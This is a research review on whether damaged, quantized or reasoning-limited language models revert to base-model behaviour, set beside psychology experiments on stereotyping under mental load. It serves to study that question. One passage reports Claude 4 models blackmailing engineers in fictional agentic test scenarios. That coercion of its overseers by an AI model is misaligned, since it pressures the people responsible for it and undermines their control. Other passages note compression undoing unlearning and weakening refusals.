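# Do damaged or resource-limited language models fall back on their pretraining?

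## What does the hypothesis claim, and what result would confirm it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train AI assistants in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. It produces a post-trained model, which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

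Engineers often round or delete some of a post-trained model's weights, the numbers it computes with, so that it fits on a smaller machine, or they cut its computation short to save time. The hypothesis is that a model weakened in this way falls back on the tendencies it had before post-training. A similar idea about people is that they lean on stereotypes when a second task takes up their attention. The hypothesis matters in practice because, as *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) points out, developers tune behaviour at full precision without considering how later compression will affect it.

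The hypothesis claims that damage moves a post-trained model's behaviour towards that of its own base model, and further than general damage would move it. Poorer instruction-following is not enough to show this, because nearly any damage causes it. To confirm the hypothesis, a researcher has to know what the base model does and find the damaged model doing that in particular.

### The two stages of training

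A base model continues text, while a post-trained model treats a request as something to act on. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", because a list of requests is an ordinary kind of text, while a post-trained model begins its reply "Tiramisu is made by". In practice, base-like output looks like the usual ways in which base models mishandle a question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists these: they repeat the question, invent further questions, add background around it, or answer it in a form that people find unhelpful.

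Post-training replaces behaviors learned in pretraining by several methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Reasoning training rewards the model for reaching correct answers through written steps. All of these methods change the base model's weights, and the difference between the old and new weights is called the weight update.

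The depth of the change made by post-training matters here because a shallow change might be easy to undo. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in a smaller model, Llama-2-7B. The base model's answers beat those of its instruction-tuned version only 2.4% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Yet when given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a good response for some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, against 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model could already match answers to requests, but it gave all such answers a low probability compared with other continuations.

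Lin and colleagues compared base and post-trained models token by token. They let a post-trained model write an answer, then checked which token the base model would have ranked first at each position. On average, the two agreed at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the post-trained model's choice was among the base model's top three. The disagreements were concentrated near the start of an answer and mostly involved style and refusals, in words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". These models were small by present standards, and post-training has grown since. Even so, the result suggests that a damaged model's agreement with its base model on most tokens isn't evidence of reversion, because the undamaged model agrees with the base model on most tokens too. Evidence of reversion has to come from the minority of positions where the undamaged model and the base model differ.

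### Ways to take capacity away

Degradation is any loss of usable capacity, and researchers cause it in five main ways. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision by rounding it to one of a small set of values, sixteen for 4-bit storage and eight for 3-bit. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether parameters are all kept at reduced precision or some are removed entirely.

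The other three can leave the stored weights unchanged. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and early exit takes the output from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Noise injection adds random numbers either to the weights or to the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes. The third method limits how much the model reasons before it answers. This leaves the weight update from post-training unchanged, so if the model gives base-like answers under a short reasoning limit, it must have failed to use its post-training rather than lost it.

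### How far post-training moves a model from people

An experiment can detect a return to pretrained behavior only if base and post-trained models behave differently. The broadest measurement of that difference is in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026), which compared both kinds of model with people. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and everything the person did.

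The researchers fed these transcripts to models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and recorded the probability each model assigned to the person's actual response. Their score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better prediction. They then compared each post-trained model with its own base model using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Post-trained models predicted people less well in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. These effects are slight, since even 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

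The gap has also grown across generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training changed which answers models favoured. They counted how often a model's favourite answer matched the person's, and the count fell after post-training. Models that had only become more certain would also miss the noisiness of human choices, but their count would have stayed the same or risen. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found a similar drift in written text. It gave base and post-trained models the same human-written openings, and the post-trained models' continuations shared less wording with a body of human text.

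A damaged model that starts to look more human has not necessarily reverted to its pretraining, because base models don't always predict human behaviour better than post-trained ones. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on human decisions in games. In games of several rounds, such as bargaining and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models predicted people better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in choices between simple lotteries, by about two to one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pulls a model towards what people ought to do, which is a fair guide to behaviour until the players have a history of favours and grudges.

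Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found a base-model advantage in every domain they covered, including risky choice. The results may differ because their transcripts give the model a person's earlier choices, whereas Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery on its own. Whatever the cause, similarity to humans is a rough measure of similarity to the base model, so a test of reversion should compare the damaged model with its base model directly.

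### Three things called a "prior"

Writers on this subject often say that a weakened model falls back on its priors, meaning tendencies it learned earlier that shape its output when current information or control is weak. The word "prior" covers at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Pretraining prior" sometimes means the behaviour of the base model as a whole. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Teaching Claude Why* to explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. The models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests had the model act through software tools. They argue that, because the training didn't cover this setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as the AI characters in its pretraining text would.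 The model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour. This is evidence for reversion in undamaged models, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute to gaps in training coverage rather than a lack of capacity.

Other writers are referring to the frequency of words and phrases in the training text. A forum post called *the base model lens* gives the example of a well-known riddle whose answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models may give this answer even when the riddle has been reworded so that it no longer fits. The post attributes this to pretraining text containing the original many times and the variants hardly ever. Here too the models are intact. Frequent phrases can dominate both base and post-trained models, so a damaged model that falls back on them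 is not necessarily becoming more like a base model.

The last meaning is learned social association, such as a link between an occupation and a sex. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* found that 6–21% of test items on which models had shown no bias became biased after 3-bit rounding. This would count as reversion to an old association only if the base model also gave biased answers on those items. It may not have, because post-training can introduce biases too. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases that the base models lacked.

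### Four things damage can do

Suppose post-training has taught a model some behaviour, and degradation then changes how often the behaviour appears. There are four broad possibilities.

A damaged model may revert to an earlier state. The cleanest example comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. According to *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), some unlearning methods make only slight changes to weights throughout the model. Rounding can then map the changed weights and the original ones to the same values, which leaves a model nearly indistinguishable from the one before unlearning. That earlier model isn't necessarily a base model, but the same reasoning applies. Some theorists expect post-training in general to be undone in this way because they think trained models are "elastic".

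A damaged model may simply break down rather than fall back on its pretraining. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often a damaged model's top choice of token differs from the intact model's. Plain rounding to 2 bits changed 94–100% of the choices. Based on the agreement that Lin and colleagues found between base and post-trained models, a full return to the base model would change only roughly a quarter of them. The two studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is rough, but the change Felicio measured is far too large to be a return to the base model.

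A subtler possibility is selective loss, where the trained behaviour fades, other abilities survive, and what replaces the behaviour does not resemble a base model's output. *UniComp* (2026), an evaluation of several compression methods, found that pruned models kept most of their scores on factual knowledge while instruction following and reasoning fell sharply. Knowledge comes largely from pretraining and instruction following from post-training, so this pattern is consistent with reversion, but it doesn't establish it, because a model can fail an instruction in other ways. It may ignore a length limit or lose track halfway through, whereas a model that had reverted might respond to a request for a recipe by writing a second request.

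Degradation can also strengthen what fine-tuning added. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had picked up a preference for pandas through fine-tuning. One 4-bit rounding method amplified the preference, raising the average probability of the model's top answer from 70% to 81%, while base models and control models became only marginally more certain. Reversion to pretraining would weaken the preference, so it can't explain this result.

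### The four-cell design

To separate these outcomes, an experiment must test the base model and the post-trained model, each both intact and degraded. Psychologists have used the same design on people, with bias training in place of post-training and a mental load in place of damage. The researcher gives all four models the same prompts and labels each output "trained" if it shows the behaviour that post-training taught, "base-like" if it matches what the intact base model typically does with that prompt, and "neither" otherwise.

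In a hypothetical example, the intact post-trained model gives the trained answer to a set of prompts 90% of the time, and the base model gives it 20% of the time. A researcher then damages the post-trained model in two different ways, and each reduces its rate of trained answers to 60%.

| Model (invented figures) | Trained | Base-like | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained, intact | 90% | 7% | 3% |
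| Base, intact | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Post-trained, damaged by method A | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Post-trained, damaged by method B | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Methods A and B both reduce trained answers by 30 points, so counting only those answers would not distinguish them. Only method A suggests reversion, because 28 of the 30 points go to base-like answers. Under method B, only 3 points do, and the other 27 go to outputs that neither intact model tends to produce.

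Damaged models can also give the base model's favourite answer by chance. On multiple-choice questions with four options, one the trained answer and one the base model's favourite, damage might scatter the lost answers evenly over the three other options. A third of the 30 points would then go to the base model's favourite, and the base-like share would reach 17%. Method A is well above that. With only two options the test fails, because every lost trained answer counts as base-like and the last bin is always empty. Safety studies often come close to this problem. They report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and that rate can fall either because a model now continues the harmful text, as a base model might, or because it has started to babble.

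The remaining cell, the degraded base model, shows what damage does when there is no post-training to lose. If method A also raised the base model's share of base-like answers from 75% to 88%, then the method would make those answers more likely regardless of training, perhaps because they are short or come first in the list. At least part of the rise in the post-trained model would then not be due to reversion.

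Prompt format can also distort the comparison. Post-trained models usually receive a request inside a template that marks who is speaking, and base models usually don't. Shapira and colleagues ran both kinds of model in both formats to control for this. The base models' lead in games of several rounds shrank from almost ten to one to about five to one when both models had the same format, either plain text or the template, so format accounted for some of the gap and the weights for the rest.

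Published experiments come close to the design without completing it. *Model Medicine* (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models under 24 perturbations each, which fills the four cells, but it tracked whether a prediction survived and not what kind of answer replaced it. The panda study also has all four cells. Rounding only the output layer to 3 bits cut the trained models' panda answers from 53–56% to 41–42%, closer to the base model's rate, which stayed at about 17%. Fine-tuning had not changed the output layer, so the preference weakened even though the weight update was still in place. The panda rate doesn't show whether the lost answers went to the animals that the base model tends to name or to others.

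### Three controls

Even if the result looks like method A, the trained behaviour might have failed only because it was difficult, since harder tasks tend to fail first. Testing an equally difficult skill that the model learned in pretraining would check for this. If both decline together, the fragility is unrelated to the stage at which the model learned them.

Equal accuracy in the intact model is poor evidence that two skills are equally difficult, though. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) predicted how compression would affect a model's abilities from how they declined under random damage. These predictions were more accurate than those based on intact accuracy, and their error was 44–46% lower than when all abilities were assumed to decline at the same rate. A fair comparison therefore needs a skill that holds up about as well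 as the trained behaviour when the base model is randomly damaged.

A second control is to degrade a model that post-training has made worse at something. Ordinary damage should make that model worse still, while reversion should make it better. In most studies, post-training has improved the model's behaviour, so both explanations predict that degrading it will make its behaviour worse. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Models from the Qwen2.5 family were trained on maths problems whose worked solutions had been shuffled, and their accuracy on school-level maths fell. Compressing the weight update then recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

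The experiment compressed only the update, so it shows that the effects of harmful training can disappear, but not whether they would if the whole model were compressed. A return to the base model may also not fully explain the result. In one set of comparisons, the model scored 28.7–31.8% with parts of the update that excluded its strongest component, above the base model's 25.0%.

Centaur, a model from Binz and colleagues, is another candidate for this control. Extra training on human responses made it better at predicting people's behaviour, even in experiments it had not seen. If degraded models revert to their pretraining, degrading Centaur should make it behave less like people, while degrading an ordinary assistant should make it behave more like them.

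The third control measures distance between whole probability distributions, which avoids having to sort answers into bins. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a reference distribution *P* and another distribution *Q* over the same possible tokens *v*, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as *Q* gives lower probability to outcomes that are likely under *P*. Researchers compute it at each position in a text, giving both models the same preceding words, and average the values.

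Papers on compression usually report the divergence from the intact model, which measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) explains this limitation by counting changed test results. If rounding makes a model fail ten test items it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its score stays the same although twenty results have changed.

The invented example has the same problem. If we treat the three shares in each row of the table as a probability distribution, the divergence from the intact post-trained model is nearly the same for both methods, at 0.24 for method A and 0.27 for method B. The divergence from the base model is 1.50 for the intact post-trained model, 1.20 for the method B model and only 0.35 for the method A model, so a test of reversion needs to measure both distances.

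The method B model also ended up somewhat nearer to the base model, although its answers had mostly scattered. Damage that spreads probability around tends to do this, so a small move towards the base model proves little unless it is compared with the effect of random noise. Across Felicio's 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, the common compression methods shifted the gap between the two leading tokens by about as much as random noise of equal overall size, with ratios between 0.915 and 1.005. Felicio counted changed decisions and did not test whether they led towards a base model, but the natural starting assumption is still that compression pushes a model in no special direction. To show that rounding has a particular pull towards pretraining, a researcher would need to find that a rounded model lands closer to its base than a noisy copy that has moved equally far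 from the intact model. A tie would not rule out reversion, since noise may cause some too, and a comparison with the degraded base model would then be needed to decide.

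## Do people under mental load stereotype more, and does the finding replicate?

Psychologists tested a human version of the reversion hypothesis long before language models existed. People pick up stereotypes (beliefs about what members of a social group are like) from the culture around them. They can set a stereotype aside and judge someone by what that person does, but on the usual account this takes attention. Experimenters therefore impose a cognitive load, which is a demand on working memory or attention, usually by giving people a second task such as remembering a number. They then check whether people's judgements become more stereotyped.

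Mental load of this kind is more like a limit on a model's reasoning than like rounding or pruning its weights, because it takes up a person's capacity without changing what they have learned. The experiments below also didn't train anyone out of a stereotype first, so they test whether load strengthens an old tendency, not whether it undoes later training.

### Load can block a stereotype or strengthen it

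Daniel Gilbert and Gregory Hixon published the best-known experiments in 1991 in *The Trouble of Thinking*. They distinguished two steps in stereotyping: activation, when a stereotype comes to mind, and application, when it influences a judgement about someone.

Their first experiment, with 71 participants, tested activation. Participants watched a video in which either an Asian or a white assistant held up cards with incomplete words, and they filled in the missing letters. A few of the fragments could become either an ordinary word or a word tied to a stereotype of Asian people. For example, S_Y could be "sky" or "shy", and RI_E could be "ride" or "rice". Half the participants had to rehearse an eight-digit number throughout. People who saw the Asian assistant came up with more of the stereotypic words than people who saw the white assistant, but only when they weren't rehearsing a number.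 The load seems to have stopped the stereotype from coming to mind.

The second experiment, with 111 participants, also tested whether people applied the stereotype. After the word fragments, participants listened to the assistant describe her daily life and then rated her personality. The load during the fragments was again the eight-digit number, and the load during the listening stage was watching for a target on a screen. Participants had both loads, only one, or neither, and only one of these four groups rated the Asian assistant more stereotypically than the white one.

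| Load during the word fragments | Load while listening | Ratings of the Asian assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not stereotyped |
| No | Yes | Stereotyped |
| Yes | No | Not stereotyped |
| Yes | Yes | Not stereotyped |

Gilbert and Hixon argue that people in the stereotyping group had been free to think of the stereotype but then lacked the attention to look past it. People with no load probably thought of the stereotype too, but they could take in what the assistant said about herself. People who were busy from the start hadn't thought of the stereotype, so being busy later made no difference.

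This complicates the simple claim that anyone short of mental capacity falls back on older beliefs. Bringing a belief to mind also takes some capacity, and the load increased stereotyping only when it began after the stereotype had come to mind. People who were busy throughout stereotyped no more than people who weren't busy at all.

The samples were small for such a complicated pattern. If the groups were roughly equal, the second experiment had about 14 people for each combination of loads and assistant. With two groups of that size, the chance of detecting a difference reaches 80% only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is far larger than most effects in social psychology. When a small experiment does reach significance, the estimated effect also tends to be too large.

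It is also hard to check whether a load has worked. A participant who can't repeat the number at the end may have ignored it, or may have found it so demanding that it used up all their attention. *Stereotype Efficiency Reconsidered* (Sherman, Lee and colleagues, 1998) followed Gilbert and Hixon's suggestion to drop anyone who got four or more of the eight digits wrong. This rule removes people who plainly weren't trying, but it may also remove some of those whom the load affected most.

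### Stereotypes as a way of saving effort

Gilbert and Hixon built on the older idea that stereotypes save time and effort. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in 1922 that people have no time to get to know everyone they meet, so they notice one familiar trait and fill in the rest from pictures already in their heads. Later psychologists called people "cognitive misers", who think hard about others only when they must. According to *Stop Stereotyping*, a later review, this is still the dominant explanation of why people keep stereotyping even though it often embarrasses them.

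If stereotypes save effort, people should use them more when they have less mental capacity to spare, and a good deal of evidence from the 1980s and 1990s suggested that they do. Sherman and colleagues list the main findings. Bodenhausen (1990) found more stereotyped judgements among people tested at the time of day when they were least alert. Macrae, Hewstone and Griffiths (1993) found a similar shift in people who had a second task to do. Other studies reported it when judgements were difficult, and when people were anxious or even in a good mood. Such different methods are unlikely to share a single flaw, but several of them change more than capacity, and anxious or cheerful people may judge others differently for other reasons.

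Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen (1994) tested whether using a stereotype frees up attention for other tasks. Their participants formed an impression of someone from a list of traits while listening to a recording about the geography and economy of Indonesia. Some of them also saw a label for the person, such as "doctor" or "skinhead". Those who saw the label remembered more of the traits that fitted it and did better on a multiple-choice test about Indonesia. The label apparently made the impression easier to form, which left more attention for the recording.

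This result is often cited beside Gilbert and Hixon's, but the two studies tested opposite causal directions, and either effect could exist without the other. Macrae and colleagues tested whether having a stereotype frees mental capacity, while Gilbert and Hixon tested whether losing capacity increases stereotyping.

Psychologists proposed two mechanisms for the effort-saving account. In both, a stereotype filters incoming information. The weaker version holds that facts which fit a stereotype are easier to understand, so those are the facts a busy person takes in. The stronger version adds that busy people direct their attention towards facts that fit and away from facts that don't, because the exceptions are tiring to explain.

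### What busy people notice

Sherman and colleagues thought the stronger version was wrong. Under their encoding flexibility model, a busy person grasps stereotype-consistent facts almost at once, which frees some attention for the facts that don't fit. The person examines those facts more closely but may still fail to work out what they mean.

To test this, they told students about a man called Bob Hamilton, described as either a skinhead or a priest. The students read sentences about his behaviour, including ten kind acts, such as giving a stranger a quarter for a phone call, ten unkind ones, such as shoving his way to a good seat at the cinema, and ten that were neither. The kind acts fitted the stereotype of a priest and clashed with that of a skinhead, and the unkind acts did the reverse. Some students held an eight-digit number in memory while they read. Across five experiments, the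 researchers changed only what they measured and how they presented the sentences.

| Experiment (participants) | Measure | No load: consistent / inconsistent | Load: consistent / inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (54) | Time spent reading each act, in milliseconds | 3,113 / 3,078 | 3,371 / 3,694 |
| 2 (78) | Delay in responding to a tone while reading, in milliseconds | 300 / 308 | 337 / 357 |
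| 3 (50) | Accuracy in recognising the acts later (1 is perfect) | 0.905 / 0.921 | 0.812 / 0.876 |
| 4 (57) | Share of briefly flashed words from the sentences identified | 0.510 / 0.572 | 0.505 / 0.550 |
| 5 (102) | Share of briefly flashed trait words identified | 0.533 / 0.559 | 0.554 / 0.512 |

In the first three experiments, students under load gave more attention to acts that clashed with the stereotype. They read these acts for longer and reacted more slowly to a tone played during them. When a consistent and an inconsistent act appeared on screen together for four seconds, the students later recognised the inconsistent one better. The strong filter account predicts the opposite of each result.

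The last experiment tested whether students understood what Bob's acts implied about him, which is the other half of the model. After reading about him, they tried to identify words flashed on a screen for 33 milliseconds. The words were traits his acts implied, such as "hostile" or "neighborly", though none had appeared in the sentences. People identify a word more easily if its meaning is already in mind. Under load, students did better with traits that fitted the stereotype, and without load there was no reliable difference. So busy students understood the acts that didn't fit the stereotype less well, even though they had looked harder at them.

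The statistical support is weaker than the averages suggest. The model predicts an interaction, meaning that load should change the gap between consistent and inconsistent acts. Finding a significant gap with load but not without it doesn't establish this, because the two gaps may hardly differ. The interaction was significant in the first experiment but not in the second or third, where the chance of a result at least that large with no real effect was 13% for recognition and higher for the tones. It was significant when the researchers pooled all three. In the fourth experiment load made no difference, and in the fifth the interaction was right at the conventional 5% threshold. Overall, the evidence modestly favours the model over the strong filter.

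Sherman, Conrey and Groom (2004), in *Encoding Flexibility Revisited*, ran a larger test with 196 students. Two of Bob's acts appeared side by side for three seconds, then an X replaced one of them. People react faster to an X when they are already looking there. Without a load, the 92 students who did this part reacted faster when the X replaced a consistent act (426 milliseconds, against 494 for an inconsistent one). Under load the difference disappeared, with a slight reversal (458 against 439), and this time the interaction was significant.

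Students also had to pick out words that looked like words from the sentences, such as "shell" for "shelf". For sentences about inconsistent acts, students under load identified 30% of the look-alikes, compared with 23% for students without load. It is striking that a second task improved memory, even if only for how the words looked.

The two accounts also disagree about what load does to a person's goals. In the strong filter account, a person who sets out to be fair gives up that aim when short of capacity and reverts to the default of looking for confirmation. Sherman, Conrey and Groom argue instead that the person keeps the aim but pursues it in ways that use less capacity. They cite experiments by Plaks and colleagues (2001) on people's beliefs about character. People who thought character was fixed paid more attention to stereotype-consistent information, especially under load, while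 people who thought it could change paid more attention to the exceptions. Load exaggerated each group's existing tendency, so there may be no single default for people to revert to.

Whether people seem to stereotype more under mental load depends on what the experimenter measures. When busy people give an overall judgement or report whatever they can recall, their answers generally lean towards the stereotype. But eye tracking may show that they pay more attention to information that contradicts the stereotype, and memory tests may show that they remember its wording better.

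### Losing the exception without gaining the stereotype

People also draw conclusions about each other without meaning to. *Capacity and Comprehension* (Wigboldus, Sherman and colleagues, 2004) tested whether mental load makes these conclusions more stereotyped. Someone who reads that a man stepped on his girlfriend's feet during the foxtrot will tend to think "clumsy", even when not asked for an opinion of him. To detect this inference, the experimenters show the sentence, then the word "clumsy", and ask whether the word was in the sentence. People who have drawn the inference take longer to correctly answer "no", so a slower answer indicates a stronger inference.

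In the first experiment, 116 American students were given sentences about people with typically Asian or white names. Some sentences implied traits from the stereotype of Asian Americans (shy, smart, hardworking), and others implied contrary traits (aggressive, conceited, dumb). When the names were Asian and students had to remember an eight-digit number, they took 1,051 milliseconds to reject the stereotypic traits and 1,003 to reject the contrary ones. Without the memory load, there was no such gap. However, the effect of load on this pattern was not statistically significant (p just under 0.10).

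The second experiment gave a cleaner result, with a clearly significant effect of load. The label "skinhead", "girl" or, as a neutral comparison, "human" flashed on the screen for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for people to read consciously, before a sentence such as "X hits the saleswoman". The 68 Dutch students had to remember either one digit or five. The label made no difference to those remembering one digit. Among those remembering five, rejection times averaged 658 milliseconds after a label that fitted the behaviour, 659 after the neutral label and 623 after a label that clashed with it.

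These three averages include a neutral baseline, which most of the other experiments lack. Load tilted people's judgments towards the stereotype by weakening the inference that a girl who hits someone is aggressive. It didn't make people any readier to see a skinhead as aggressive, since that inference was no stronger than the one they drew about an unlabelled human. In the terms used earlier for models, this is closer to selective loss than to the return of an old answer. An experiment that compared only the consistent and inconsistent conditions would have missed the difference.

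Wigboldus and colleagues warn against reading too much into the lack of an increase in stereotypic inferences. The behaviours they chose implied traits so strongly that people may already have been making these inferences at full strength. Stereotypes might still strengthen inferences from more ambiguous behaviour.

Wigboldus, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported in 2003 that stereotypes weaken contrary inferences in people who had no second task, but the 2004 experiments found no such effect without a substantial load. The proposed explanation is that the earlier sessions were long and tired people out, which would have acted as a load. That may be right, but nobody had measured the tiredness, and the explanation is hard to disprove if any effect found without a second task can be attributed to a hidden load.

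### When load reduces stereotyping

The most direct contrary evidence comes from Nolan, Haslam and colleagues (1999), in *An examination of resource-based and fit-based theories of stereotyping under cognitive load*. They started from a different idea, that stereotypes help people make sense of a situation. If so, people should use a stereotype when it fits what they see, and working out that it fits should take some thought. Load should then reduce stereotyping.

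The researchers used a "who said what" task, in which participants are given statements by several speakers and later try to match each statement to its speaker. Participants who keep confusing speakers within a group, but not across groups, have evidently been sorting them by group. In the first experiment, the speakers mostly behaved in line with their group's stereotype, and participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Within-group confusions fell steadily as the load rose. In the second experiment, the researchers created load by varying how long participants saw the material. The manipulation worked, but stereotyping did not change.

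The first result contradicts the simple effort-saving account. It fits better with Gilbert and Hixon's result, in which busy participants also failed to bring a stereotype to mind. People sort speakers into groups before judging them, so a load that disrupts the sorting could reduce confusions and still make people rely more on any stereotype they do retrieve. Nolan and colleagues measured the sorting but not the judgements, so their experiments can't rule this out.

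### How well the findings have held up

Nearly all of this work was done before psychologists began registering their predictions and analyses in advance, a practice that makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. A replication of the main claim would have to vary load and measure stereotyping. Gilbert and Hixon, Sherman and colleagues, Nolan and colleagues, and Wigboldus and colleagues all did both, but the later replication studies each leave out at least one. No direct replication of Gilbert and Hixon's experiments seems to have been published, so their four-group pattern still depends on the original samples.

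The closest large study is *When the punk wishes you a great day, he still appears friendly* (Mangels and Degner, 2023). Its four preregistered experiments had 1,004 participants, compared with a combined 1,681 in the 24 earlier experiments on stereotypes and unintended trait inferences. It used 33 behaviours, while most earlier studies used between six and fourteen. Participants read, for example, that a bodybuilder, an old man or a person called Leslie "picked up a stack of boxes like it was nothing". They then had to say whether the word "strong" had been in the sentence.

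In every experiment, people inferred the trait from the behaviour, whether or not it fitted the stereotype of the person described. In the first, with 230 participants, an implied trait slowed responses by 60 milliseconds when it fitted the stereotype, 50 when there was no stereotype and 48 when it clashed, but these figures did not differ reliably. In the second, with 77 participants, Mangels and Degner looked for an effect of stereotypes on errors and again found none. For the third, they copied the older studies more closely, using only six behaviours and repeating them with different people. Stereotypes now had an effect, with delays of 90, 72 and 45 milliseconds in the same order. But when they assigned 470 new participants to either the repetitive version or the original one, the repetitive version no longer showed a significant effect. The original version now showed a marginal one,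 which disappeared under ten of the fifteen ways of handling unusually slow responses.

None of these experiments included a cognitive load. The second required participants to answer within 750 milliseconds, but this deadline is a poor substitute for load. The sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, so participants had plenty of time to take in who had done what. Everyone also faced the same deadline, so there was no unhurried group to compare them with.

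The results are strong evidence against the 2003 finding that stereotypes block contrary inferences in people who have nothing else to do. They are consistent with the 2004 finding about load, because Wigboldus and colleagues also found no effect in people with little or no load. Mangels and Degner note that nobody has yet replicated the effect of load on these inferences. The older load experiments used the same small sets of repeated sentences and allowed the same freedom in handling slow responses, which is reason enough to treat their results as provisional.

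*Automatic Activation of Age Stereotypes* examines the earlier step, in which a stereotype comes to mind. In three preregistered experiments with 211 participants in total, people saw a young or an old face and then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. If an old face brings the stereotype to mind, people should recognise words that belong to it, such as "lonely", faster. They didn't, even though they had to remember the face's age and got it right about 90% of the time in the first two experiments. An earlier meta-analysis by Kidder and colleagues (2018) also found almost no such effect in tasks where the stereotype couldn't hint at which key to press.

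This makes Gilbert and Hixon's starting point less secure. They assumed that merely watching an Asian assistant would bring the stereotype to mind in people who weren't busy, and their first experiment seemed to confirm it. But their participants completed word fragments, which leaves time to search for ideas, whereas people recognising a word respond in well under a second. A suitable context may also activate a stereotype. In other experiments cited in the age study, people recognised "slow" more easily after an old person crossing the street, but not after one watering flowers. Perhaps people retrieve stereotypes when a situation calls for them. If so, load could interfere with retrieval in some settings and have nothing to interfere with in others.

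The one retest of the idea that stereotypes free up attention also failed to support it. *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?* (Henesy, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, repeated the first study of Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen with similar materials and procedures. Giving people a stereotype label did not improve their performance on the second task. A single student project isn't enough to overturn a published result, especially since Henesy changed some features to address limitations of the original. The thesis also didn't test how a shortage of mental capacity affects stereotyping.

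Two much larger projects tested methods from neighbouring fields. One concerned hostile priming, in which an idea already in mind affects the impression of a new person. This resembles the application step in Gilbert and Hixon. Srull and Wyer reported in 1979 that people who had just worked with sentences about hostile acts saw more hostility in the ambiguous behaviour of a man called Donald. Donald's story became a standard tool, including in research on stereotypes. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer* (2018) repeated the experiment in many laboratories. The original difference was about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and in the replications it was 0.08. The experiment involved no mental load and no social group, and a few minutes with some sentences is a weak substitute for a belief held since childhood. The replication is still relevant because the original was a well-regarded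 result about how activated ideas affect impressions.

The other project tested ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Researchers define self-control partly as the ability to override a predominant response, so the theory is close to the idea that people fall back on old habits. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested it in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. In some laboratories, participants crossed out letters under easy or demanding rules and then tried to solve unsolvable puzzles, where persistence was the measure of self-control. In others, they wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions and then answered questions that required careful estimation.

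Depleted and undepleted participants differed by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under the moderate effect the researchers had specified in advance. The preregistered rules excluded 30% of participants, mostly for errors, language or using a phone. With everyone included, the difference became statistically significant but was still tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations.

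Ego depletion comes from what people did before a task, whereas cognitive load competes for their attention during it. A failure of the first method doesn't mean that the second fails, and holding digits in memory almost certainly interferes with other thinking. In the second experiment by Wigboldus and colleagues, people misremembered five-digit numbers on 24% of trials and one-digit numbers on 3%. The depletion result is more of a problem for claims that tired people stereotype more, such as Bodenhausen's. It isn't decisive even there, because Vohs and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that the depletion effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue.

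## Does mental load undo bias training in people?

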